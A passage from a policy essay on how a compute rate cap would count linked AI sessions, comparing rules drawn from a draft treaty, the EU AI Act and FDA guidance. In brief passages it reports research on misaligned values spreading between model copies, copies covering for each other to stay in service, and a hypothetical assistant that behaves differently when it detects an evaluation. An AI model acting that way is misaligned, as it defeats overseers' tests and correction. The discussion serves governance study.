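Patel suggests that the gains may follow a power law in the number of copies, but he gives no exponent. If the gain grew as n^0.1, a million copies would gain about four times as much as one. A regulator who counted them together would record a million times as much compute. That seems a serious problem for the argument, because the FLOP/s counted under a cap rise in proportion to the number of copies, and the benefit of pooling may be far from proportional.

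There are two decent replies. The first is that training compute also has diminishing returns, which Patel compares to a power law as well, and caps on it can still make sense because developers increase it by large factors. The second is that his two essays are more compatible than they first appear. Returns diminish when the copies are all consultants, but a thousand copies in each of a thousand occupations would make a million copies with little overlap in what they learn. A pool is therefore most powerful when its copies do very different work. Under the fourth premise, the regulator would add up a million consultants in the same way as a million copies spread across occupations.

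Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also argued in reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a pool of copies might not become superintelligent very quickly if learning a lot from a little experience takes a huge amount of compute. He estimates that a human lifetime uses perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, while training runs would soon use 10^27. If AIs could learn as efficiently as the best people on the same compute, existing compute would be enough for vastly superhuman systems. He concludes that AIs must either learn less from each experience or use more compute to learn from it.

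At the full rate cap, a system would use a human lifetime's compute in 50 minutes. If it needed a thousand times as much compute as a person to learn the same things, a lifetime's learning would take 35 days. Greenblatt's point therefore makes Patel's forecast less alarming but a compute cap more useful, since learning that needed little compute could stay within almost any cap.

It also suggests that much of the compute may go to the learning process. When a provider trains on everything its sessions produce, about three quarters of the compute goes to the central learner. Nobody disputes that the learner is one system, so a regulator could limit it without deciding whether the sessions are also one system.

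### Learning together and acting together

Suppose a million copies of an AI agent each do one customer's accounts, and every night the provider trains them all on the day's work. They all get better at accounting, but this training is all they share. No copy knows what the others are doing, none thinks faster because the others exist, and each customer still has only one copy working on their accounts.

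The total cap seems better suited to this case, because pooling builds up knowledge over time and Aguirre's causal count already adds the sessions behind that knowledge to the stock. Adding the same sessions to the flow would treat an increase in what each copy knows as an increase in how fast one agent works.

People already pool knowledge through libraries and science, which supports this objection. A surgeon in Lagos and a surgeon in Lima may use the same technique because they read the same journal, but nobody would call them one surgeon or add up their hours. Hinton would presumably reply that people share knowledge slowly and lose much of it on the way, whereas copies of a model could all have a new technique the same day. That is a big difference in speed, but sharing a technique faster wouldn't make the two surgeons one person.

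A better reply drops the claim that the copies are one agent. Science isn't an agent either, yet it can change the world faster than any one scientist can. If a million copies did research and built on one another's results every hour, people might be unable to follow the work, even if no copy had a plan for the whole. Aguirre's chief executive would understand just as little whether or not the employees shared a mind. This reply justifies counting the researchers together, but not the accountants, whose work is never combined.

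For lawyers, the copies' goals matter most. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask how law could hold AI agents liable for harm. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that blames Anna whenever either misbehaves. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

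Arbel and colleagues conclude that AI agents must be counted by the structure of their goals, regardless of what knowledge they share. Two AIs with different goals would be separate agents even if each remembered everything the other did, and two with the same goal would be one agent even if they had nothing else in common. This test is meant for deterrence, however, and a compute cap has to work even if nobody can tell what an AI's goals are.

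Pooled learning could still lead to shared goals. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that values as well as facts can spread between copies, through shared memory or pooled weight updates. A model that thinks about its aims during a session can save its conclusions to memory, and other copies that read the same memory may adopt those conclusions.

Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, explains why some values might spread more than others. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that desire on to later copies, unlike a copy that only wants to finish a spreadsheet. So a desire for long-term influence might become common in a shared memory even if it was rare at first.

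The evidence so far is indirect. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites "spiral personas", chatbot characters that encouraged users to share prompts that would bring out the same character elsewhere. People had to copy these prompts across themselves. Direct spread through memory is still a prediction, although OpenAI's goblins show that a habit can pass from one model to the next without anyone intending it. People and monitoring programs can read text, but a change to a model's values through its weights might go unnoticed.

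Similar values are also not enough to make many sessions one agent. Every session on a frozen model starts with much the same values because they all come from the same training. If that were sufficient, all of ChatGPT would be one agent even without memory or updates, and pooled learning would be irrelevant. If Ana and Ben each use an agent for their taxes, each agent has the goal of finishing its own user's return, so the two resemble the selfish twins. The dangerous case is a goal that any copy could achieve for all of them, such as keeping the model in service. Copies with that goal would resemble the twins who cover for each other.

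But Patel also predicts, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, that AI minds will become more diverse as they learn from different experience. That seems likely for copies that learn separately, but regularly merging their weights would undo much of that diversity.

### One plan and no links

Sessions can also act together without learning from one another. Suppose somebody gives a million agents the same plan, under which each searches a different computer system for security flaws and breaks in if it can. The agents run on frozen weights at 10^15 FLOP/s and have no shared store. Each finishes in an hour, while one agent would need 114 years to do all the searches.

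No agent affects any other, so the case passes the noninterference test, and no agent's compute appears in another's causal graph. Each agent therefore counts as running at a hundred-thousandth of the rate cap, although together they run at ten times the cap. If a program collected all the results into one report at the end of the hour, the report's causal graph would include every agent's compute and its rate would be 10^21 FLOP/s, but the attacker could avoid this by not asking for a report.

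This is a serious counterexample to the idea that learning is what matters. The agents do in an hour what would take one agent more than a century, which is the sort of speed Aguirre wants to prevent. Any task that someone can divide into independent pieces in advance allows the same speedup.

Unlinked copies can't adapt as a group, which is an important weakness. If the first thousand agents all fail because of the same mistake in the plan, the rest will fail the same way. With a shared store, one agent could report the mistake and the others could correct it within minutes. So links make a coordinated group more capable, but coordination doesn't require them.

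The plan also distinguishes these agents from trading programs that all happen to sell the same stock. Arbel and colleagues offer two ways to group AIs. Thick identity groups them by their goals, so whether these agents belong together depends on whether each pursues the whole plan or only its own target. Thin identity ties each AI's actions to the person behind it, and here one person gave all the orders. Thin identity is far easier to check, but it would also group a customer's unrelated agents.

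### Model, instance or thread?

Philosophers have been working on a closely related question. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what a user is actually addressing. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe his four main candidates and the difficulties with each. A rate cap would count very different amounts of compute depending on which one a regulator chose:

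| Candidate | Difficulty | What a rate cap would add up |
|---|---|---|
| The model, meaning the design and weights in the abstract | It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones | Every session on the same weights |
| The physical instance, meaning the hardware that runs the model | A conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations | Everything on the same hardware |
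| The virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation | The provider may switch models partway through | One session |
| The thread, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation so far | It can be spread over several machines and models | One session |

Chalmers thinks a user talks to the thread, because he wants whatever the user talks to to persist through the conversation and have reasonably coherent beliefs and desires, or at least something that works like them. A model as a whole fails the second condition, because it may be arguing for a tax rise in one session and against it in another. An abstract of his talk at Caltech mentions parallels with *Severance*, a television series in which employees have a procedure that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. Two sessions on one frozen model are similar, because they use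 the same network but neither has access to the other's memories.

A shared store brings some of those memories together. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* discusses a relevant analogy from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, in which a patient sees a different doctor at every appointment and each doctor reads full notes from the previous ones. Birch says the notes don't make them one doctor, and he thinks the same about successive steps of a conversation with a chatbot. The essay replies that doctors have different brains and different lives, while copies of a model have the same weights and see only the text. A copy that takes over a whole conversation is therefore in nearly the same position as the one before it.

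That reply works well for a single conversation but less well for a store, because a session that reads a store usually gets a few entries, not everything the other sessions saw. The steps within a session are also much more tightly connected. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, when a model with 70 billion parameters chooses its 101st token, it draws on the earlier ones through 64,000 separate channels, each carrying 128 numbers. A session that reads another's note gets only the words. The model could recompute those numbers from the full text, so they contain no extra information, but a note isn't the full text. Sessions that share a store are therefore more like Birch's doctors than successive steps of one conversation are.

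Some writers don't expect a single answer. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers whether a chatbot's "I" refers to the model, all the instances running at once, or only the one serving the user. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the search for the AI's physical location leads to a dead end. Beckmann and Butlin allow that the right way to count may depend on the purpose.

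Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread, so they would say that a conversation passes to a new individual when the provider switches models. This part of the dispute makes no difference to a rate cap, which concerns what runs at the same time. At any moment a conversation has one virtual instance and one thread, so its rate is the same on both views.

The number of simultaneous threads matters much more. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. On Chalmers's view, the assistant and its copies are eighteen threads, but on a view based on goals they may be one agent. Chalmers asks what a user is talking to, and the thread is a reasonable answer because the user is talking to only one of them. A regulator who wants to know how much the assistant can do in a minute has to count all eighteen.

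## Rules for deciding when linked sessions count together

A rate cap needs a rule for which sessions' compute to add together, and the rule has to work on providers that want less of it counted. A regulator could count sessions together whenever any causal path connects them, whenever they change the same weights, or whenever a store or an update passes from one user to another. A looser rule would count together only sessions that exchange enough information quickly enough, or only those that measurably influence each other. The regulator could also count sessions separately as long as the links between them follow a plan it has approved.

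Apparently no government has written any of these rules for a rate cap. But a draft treaty on superintelligence, the EU's AI Act and American rules for medical devices all deal with AI that changes after release, and they contain most of the necessary parts.

### Any causal link

Aguirre's causal definition is the strictest of the six. It covers shared stores, weight updates, retraining and the web, so sessions still count together if a provider moves what they learn from one of these channels to another. It misses only sessions that act together without affecting each other, such as a million agents that each carry out one piece of the same plan.

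The human cut-off is the easiest way around the rule. Suppose a program condenses a million sessions into 2,000 tokens of notes (about 1,500 words) every night. An editor could rewrite them in an hour or two. If the rewrite counts as a significant change, it would remove 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP a day from the count, and the notes might be just as useful as before.

To apply the rule exactly, an inspector would need the full history of everything each session read. Aguirre's related proposal on liability would require much less information. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes making developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for harm, but exempting models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. To claim the exemption, a developer would only have to supply credible estimates of its total training compute and maximum inference rate. Developers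 would therefore do the counting themselves, and how they counted linked sessions would start to matter at 10^19 FLOP/s or below.

The rule's main fault is that it groups nearly all chatbots into one system once they read one another's output on the web.

### Any change of weights

A simpler rule would be to ignore text and count sessions together only when they contribute to the same change of weights. The closest written equivalent is in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty limits training and has no fixed rate cap. Its Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradients or by another kind of search or learning. Each of Composer's five-hour updates would count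 as a training run under this definition.

A store of notes would not, however much the sessions learned from it. The article also defines the methods behind frontier models, which the treaty would restrict researchers from improving, and it leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. (The treaty separately bans developing superintelligence "by any means", so a store that somehow produced one would still break it.)

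There is a safety argument for counting sessions together only when they are linked through model weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by AI governance researchers at Oxford AIGI, points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good reason to inspect weight updates more closely, but a weaker one for leaving stores out of a rate cap, because agents can divide up a job through text alone.

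The rule therefore misses the links that let sessions work together fastest, and a provider could avoid the rule by keeping everything in notes. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, similarly criticize regulation that covers only models. Tools, prompts and teams of agents can all make a system more capable, often at low cost, without any improvement in the underlying model.

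*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of modifying a trained model by features that include what changes and how long the change lasts. Prompting and retrieval both add text to the context, but a prompt may last for one request, while a company can maintain a searchable store for years. For a compute cap, how long a link between sessions lasts matters at least as much as whether it changes the model's weights.

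The taxonomy also cites an objection by Hacker and Holweg to thresholds based on training compute. Knowledge editing, which alters particular facts inside a model, and activation steering, which adjusts a network's intermediate numbers as it runs, can change behaviour substantially with almost no compute. A rule that covered any change of weights would catch knowledge editing but not activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged.

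An inspector would need a record of every checkpoint, the sessions that contributed to it and the compute it took. Comparing the files in service with the files on record may not be enough, because *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that update their own weights in sequence while the file the developer released stays the same. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lists a stronger check among its verification methods, in which inspectors rerun a declared piece of work at their own facility. If the declared weights didn't reproduce the recorded output, something other than those weights must have been running.

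### Do update cycles add up?

Article IV of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Developers must report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and runs below that need no approval. Training a model that existed before the treaty always counts as post-training.

One Composer update takes about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP if it uses ten billion tokens, which is less than a fifth of the reporting level. If each cycle counts as a run of its own, Cursor could update the model every five hours forever without telling anyone. If the cycles add up, the total passes the ban during the 53rd:

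10^23 ÷ (1.92 × 10^21) ≈ 52.1 cycles, and 53 × 5 hours ≈ 11 days

Cursor says only that it uses "billions" of tokens per cycle, so the answer could be very different:

| Compute counted in each cycle | Total passes 10^22 (reporting) | Total passes 10^23 (ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (one billion tokens) | 11 days | 109 days |
| 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP (ten billion tokens) | 30 hours | 11 days |
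| 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP (ten billion tokens, plus the sessions that produced them) | 20 hours | 8 days |

The treaty has no clause on adding runs together. But its definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play" and large-scale searches that update parameters. Both consist of many rounds, so a series of updates might count as one long run. However, Cursor finishes, tests and releases each checkpoint before starting the next, and a company's lawyers would surely call each update a separate run.

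The 10^23 limit is there to prevent large modifications of existing models, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fifty-three small updates in a row can modify a model about as much as one big one, so the limit makes sense only if it applies to their combined compute.

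If each update counted separately, even the largest services could easily avoid the limits by splitting their training. If OpenAI had trained on every token that ChatGPT handled in early 2025, the training would have taken about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A single daily update would have used 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the ban threshold, but updates every half hour would have used 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP each, below even the reporting threshold. The treaty forbids splitting up chips, or rotating them between sites, to escape monitoring, and it would benefit from a similar clause for training runs.

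Adding up every update over a model's life would be very strict, since Composer could learn for only 11 days. A limit of 10^23 FLOP in any 12 months would allow about one ten-billion-token update a week. The developer could still try to reset the count by going back to the original weights and training on a selection of the stored sessions, so the limit should follow the data as well as the weights.

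The EU already adds up compute across a model's lifecycle, but it does so to impose extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks, rather than a ban. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle, before and after release. A provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP should keep tracking its compute throughout that lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold. A model released at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would reach it after 11 days of updates at Composer's assumed pace.

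The guidelines quote a passage of the AI Act under which the cumulative total includes work to improve a model "prior to deployment", but then advise providers to include any compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. These passages are in some tension, because live updates change the weights after deployment. The guidelines don't bind providers, so a court might eventually have to decide whether live updates belong in the total.

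Under the Commission's guidelines, a different company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. At ten billion tokens a cycle, updates would pass the first of these thresholds in about a year and the second in about four days. But the guidelines refer to the compute for "the modification", and it is again unclear whether hundreds of small modifications count as one.

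### Stores and updates that cross users

One rule would count sessions together whenever a memory store or a model update carries information from one user to another, regardless of the technique used. It would cover a shared folder that agents write to and a checkpoint trained on everyone's sessions, but not a person's own memory or separate weights for each customer.

This fits how the technology might develop. In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend notes that if models develop according to how each person uses them, there will be at least as many models as users. Regulators might then want to examine each user's version. A cross-user rule would apply only if those versions were merged back into the main model, as Patel expects in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

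When a developer merges or averages several sets of weights, the Commission's guidelines already count the compute that trained each set toward the total for the resulting model. The compute used to train separate weights for a million customers would therefore be added together once those weights were merged. However, the guidelines apply this rule only to training compute, not to a rate.

The cross-user rule does not cover a single user who runs very many agents. A company could put 200,000 agents on one account, run them at twice the rate cap and claim that nothing had passed to another user. The obvious fix is to count each user's chain of sessions as a unit too.

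A provider could also split one customer into thousands of nominal users and let them exchange files through a third-party service. Arbel and colleagues point out that even a "single" agent today is often several instances built on different models, and that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge at will. The test, as with user memory, is whether one session can read what another has written, regardless of whose account it runs on.

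An inspector can check fairly easily how sessions are linked, without reading what users typed. They can use access scopes to see which sessions can read and write a store, audit logs to see which of them did, and update records to see whose sessions went into a checkpoint. They would need the same information for outside tools, or they would miss a shared code repository.

Read literally, the cross-user rule would cover the public web, because it is a store shared across users, so the rule would have the same problem as the causal rule. A regulator could limit the cross-user rule to stores and updates that the provider or its customer controls, and include web pages only when a provider's agents use them to pass messages to each other.

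### Volume and delay

A regulator might prefer a numerical limit, under which sessions count together only if enough information passes between them in a short enough time. The draft treaty includes such a limit for chips. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if they work on a job together over a network, or if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second. The treaty's monitoring rules apply to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s.

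Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Their version of the definition also sets a memory limit equal to that of 16 H100s, to stop people from training a model across many small groups of chips. Both limits are sensible for finding training clusters, but they don't work for linked sessions. A 500-token note is about 2 kilobytes, so a 25-gigabit connection could carry 1.5 million notes a second. It could copy Composer 2's weights, about a terabyte, in under six minutes.

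The treaty's wording about chips that work on a job together might cover clusters whose agents share notes, whatever the connection speed, but a provider could argue that each agent was doing its own job. The treaty would also let inspectors restrict bandwidth, delays between chips and FLOP/s to make sure that chips permitted to run a model were not secretly training one.

A limit for sessions would have to be far lower and account for delay. For example, sessions might count together if more than 1,000 tokens a day, or the same amount of information in another form, reached one session from the others within a week. These numbers are illustrative. This rule would cover a team of agents working from common notes and a model that learns every five hours, but not a model retrained every year.

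Such a limit would miss short messages with large effects. Agents could exchange pointers to files stored elsewhere, so an inspector would have to count the files as well as the messages. A provider could also hold every exchange back until the eighth day, but a year-long project would then get only about 45 rounds of sharing instead of 365, a reduction the regulator arguably wants.

Delay would also hurt the provider, which makes evasion by waiting less attractive. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. He argues that if models learned mainly from use, a company with a gap like that would lose four months of learning while a competitor's model was already improving.

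To check the rule, an inspector would need network records and timestamps for each session's reads and writes. The timestamps are probably more useful, because they are hard to misinterpret and a provider needs them anyway to keep its data stores consistent.

### Measured influence

A regulator could instead try to measure the effects directly. The Oxford researchers suggest a drift bound, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. If it drifted too far, evaluators would have to test it again. The equivalent for a rate cap would be to remove everything that other people's sessions had contributed and measure how much worse the system became.

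Suppose linked sessions counted together when the link changed their success rate by at least five percentage points. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the shared pool added at most 4.1 points, so those users would have counted separately. The success rates have to be compared with and without only what the sessions added to the store, because text that people wrote does not link sessions.

Gains also have to be measured from a fixed starting point. If each of Composer's updates added a tenth of a point, no single update would cross the threshold, but the total gain over the original checkpoint would reach five points after 50 updates, or a little over ten days.

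Providers would have an incentive to choose tests on which sharing made little difference. The model's behavior might also hide the effects of sharing during tests, without anyone intending it. The Oxford essay describes an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, that gradually learns what an evaluation looks like and behaves more cautiously during one. In another scenario, CodeBot learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and it starts to give in more readily. A test of average success at programming would not detect either change.

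An inspector would need a frozen copy of the tested model, a version of each store without the sessions' contributions, and permission to run both on tasks the provider had not seen. This is practical for a store and for live updates, where the old checkpoint already exists. For yearly retraining, someone would have to train the new model a second time without the users' conversations, and nobody will use 3 × 10^26 FLOP for that. The Oxford researchers hope inspectors will one day be able to look inside a network and check whether particular safety mechanisms survive each update, but they acknowledge that the tools don't exist yet.

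### Changes declared in advance

Medical device regulators have dealt with learning software for years, and they ask manufacturers to say beforehand how it will change. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

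Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a law firm's summary, explains that a plan can cover changes that result from the software's continued learning. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA added a section on version control when it first finalised the guidance in December 2024. Version control matters here because a plan is of little use if nobody can tell which version was running when something went wrong.

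The AI Act uses the same idea for high-risk systems, such as those that help make decisions about people's jobs. A substantial modification generally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies (European Commission, *Article 43*). But automatic learning after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them (European Commission, *Recital 128*).

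Under a rate cap, sessions would count separately as long as the links between them stayed within an approved plan. For example, Cursor might declare that it would update one model at most once every five hours, using no more than ten billion tokens of programming sessions, and stop if a checkpoint failed certain tests. If it started to train on a different kind of work, or let agents share notes during a task, the sessions would count together until a regulator approved the change.

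A plan of this kind avoids a timing problem. Under the draft treaty, a reported training run may go ahead if the international agency has not answered within 30 days. Composer would go through 144 update cycles in that time, so separate approval for each would be impossible. The treaty lets the agency approve small changes to a training procedure in advance, and the version by Scher and colleagues adds a list of permitted techniques for larger runs. But that version is slower in another way, because it requires written approval on site from both American and Chinese inspectors.

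Approval in advance also preserves a model's certification, which weight updates normally invalidate. *In-Cell Learning* argues that this loss of certification is the main drawback of learning after release, because test reports and outside reviews all refer to one exact set of weights. Under a declared plan, the approval covers a process instead.

But a process can stay within its plan and still produce something nobody wanted. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls through the kind of training that Cursor would have declared. Providers would also write their plans as broadly as a regulator allowed, and a plan to "learn from users' work" would permit almost anything. Medical software usually has a narrow purpose, so a reviewer can check whether it still detects tumours, for example. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended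 purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems is harder to discern.

Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of transparency and missing technical details. An inspector of linked sessions would need the approved plan, a log of every version, each version's test results, and enough detail about the training data to check that the provider had kept to the plan.

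### Seven cases

In the table below, "yes" means a rule adds different users' sessions together for the rate cap, and "per user" means it adds up each user's sessions separately. The volume and influence columns use the illustrative limits above. The retrained model learns from users' conversations. People wrote the company store, but in the other cases nobody significantly edits what passes between sessions.

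| Case | Any causal link | Any change of weights | Crosses users | Volume and delay | Measured influence | Declared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| User memory | Per user | No | No | Per user | Per user, if it helps enough | Per user, unless approved |
| Read-only company store | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Store rewritten from all sessions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Needs a test | Yes, unless approved |
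| Web search | Yes | No | Yes, if taken literally | Depends on who wrote the pages and when | Needs a test | Yes, but hard to plan for |
| Five-hourly weight updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs a test | Yes, unless approved |
| Yearly retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Needs a test, at great cost | Yes, unless approved |

The rules differ most on the rewritten store and yearly retraining. A rule based on weights counts sessions together when yearly retraining links them, but separately when they share notes every night. A rate cap needs the opposite, and only the limit on volume and delay provides it. The causal rule counts sessions together in both cases, which makes sense for a total cap but not for a rate cap.

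A combination therefore seems better than any single rule. Regulators could count sessions together when they share a store or update that sessions have written, including when the store is one user's memory, and exempt links slower than some fixed delay. Approved plans could allow exceptions for cases such as Composer, where updates are frequent but each session's task stays separate. The tests of influence are probably too easy to dispute for regulators to base the count on them, but regulators could use them to choose which approved plans to review again.

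None of these rules counts sessions together if they have no memory, including the million agents that each attack a different computer on one person's orders. To cover them, a cap would also have to count together sessions that one customer starts for a common purpose. Goemans and colleagues discuss regulation through cloud companies and AI providers, which might help here because a cloud company can see who is paying for the chips even when the agents never communicate.

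### All or nothing, or in proportion?

All six rules, as described, put a session either in the group or outside it, so a small link can matter a great deal. Suppose two services each run at 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and their agents start to share a file of restaurant recommendations. Counted together, the services run at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is above the cap, although the file hardly affects what either can do. Once the agents are linked, sharing everything else does not raise the count.

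The alternative is to count other sessions in proportion to the strength of the link. If session i runs at rate rᵢ, its counted rate would be

Rᵢ = rᵢ + w × (sum of the other sessions' rates)

where w is 0 for no link and 1 for full counting. With w = 0.1, each of the two services would count as 6.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s and stay below the cap. In the service with a million sessions at 10^15 FLOP/s each, w = 0.01 gives a counted rate of about 10^19, and w = 0.1 gives about 10^20, the whole cap.

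The counted rate then depends on w. Defining w as the influence of one session on another repeats the mistake of judging a pool by its separate contributions. That influence might be one in a million, which would make the counted rate only 2 × 10^15, as if each session had a single helper.

Another approach is to estimate how much compute a lone session would need to match a session with access to the pool. If it would need four times as much, the counted rate would be 4 × 10^15. Such gains can be large. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. But this approach measures how much better each agent becomes, not how much a million of them can do together.

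The same service could therefore count as anything from 2 × 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s, depending on the value chosen for w. No experiment can settle that choice, so a provider near the cap would argue about it indefinitely.

A few fixed bands would keep some of the advantage. Regulators could count linked sessions in full if they can exchange information within a day, at a tenth if it takes up to a month, and not at all if it takes longer. The service with a million sessions would count as 10^21 FLOP/s if it pooled what they learned every night, and almost exactly 10^20 if it did so once a month. A provider would still pool every 31 days to escape the count if that were cheaper. But an inspector can check when sessions were pooled much more easily than how much they influenced each other.

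### Is it too early to choose?

Patel thinks governments shouldn't settle on AI safety rules yet. Many proposals assume that a developer trains a model, tests it and then releases it. He argues that if the developer updates the model every day from millions of sessions, the moment between training and release is no longer meaningful. Nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, so a law written now could preserve an outdated and even harmful approach. If governments want to evaluate AI companies, he would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections.

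Wilf-Townsend and the Oxford researchers described the same problem before Patel did, in December 2025 and January 2026, and both concluded that policymakers should start preparing. Wilf-Townsend expects compute thresholds such as those in the AI Act and California's SB 53 to become less reliable, because a model could gain abilities after the training that the threshold measured. Audits before release would have the same weakness.

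He also asks who would be responsible. In his example, a developer releases a model that doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through ordinary use. The agent caused the change but may be the person least able to notice or prevent it. This is also a problem for rules that regulate companies instead of models, since much of the learning would happen after the developer had finished its work. (The objection is weaker for pooled updates, which the developer itself designs and releases.)

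The Oxford essay makes more specific proposals. Besides drift bounds, it suggests logging what a model learns after release, separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour, and certifying models continuously instead of approving them once. The essay says that none of these is fully developed, and describes continual learning at scale as still some way off for the most advanced models. Cursor was already updating Tab several times a day, but on a much narrower task.

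Patel's argument is strong against one-time tests and limits on single training runs, as the treaty's trouble with five-hour cycles shows. It is weaker against a rate cap, which applies at every moment and doesn't need to distinguish training from use. But the rule for grouping sessions depends on the technology, because a legislator who today defined links as weight updates would miss most of the sharing that agents already do.

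His own proposal also needs rules made in advance. Composer would go through about 146 checkpoints between monthly inspections and about 440 between quarterly ones. Inspectors who saw only the current checkpoint would learn little about the earlier ones unless the company already had to keep records.

A rule also doesn't have to be permanent. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's agency could change its compute thresholds immediately, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require the agreement of the agency's executive council. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the Act's thresholds without a new law, and the Commission plans to review its guidelines as the technology changes. A government could put off choosing between the six rules and start with the records that most of them need: who can write to each store, which sessions wrote to it, when other sessions read it, and which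 sessions contributed to each checkpoint.

Some of those records, such as the old versions of Anthropic's memory stores, may be gone by the time anyone requires them. The best argument for caution is privacy. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of each person's AI could be intrusive, and logs of what people asked certainly would be. But session numbers, times and FLOP totals would mostly be enough for counting compute.
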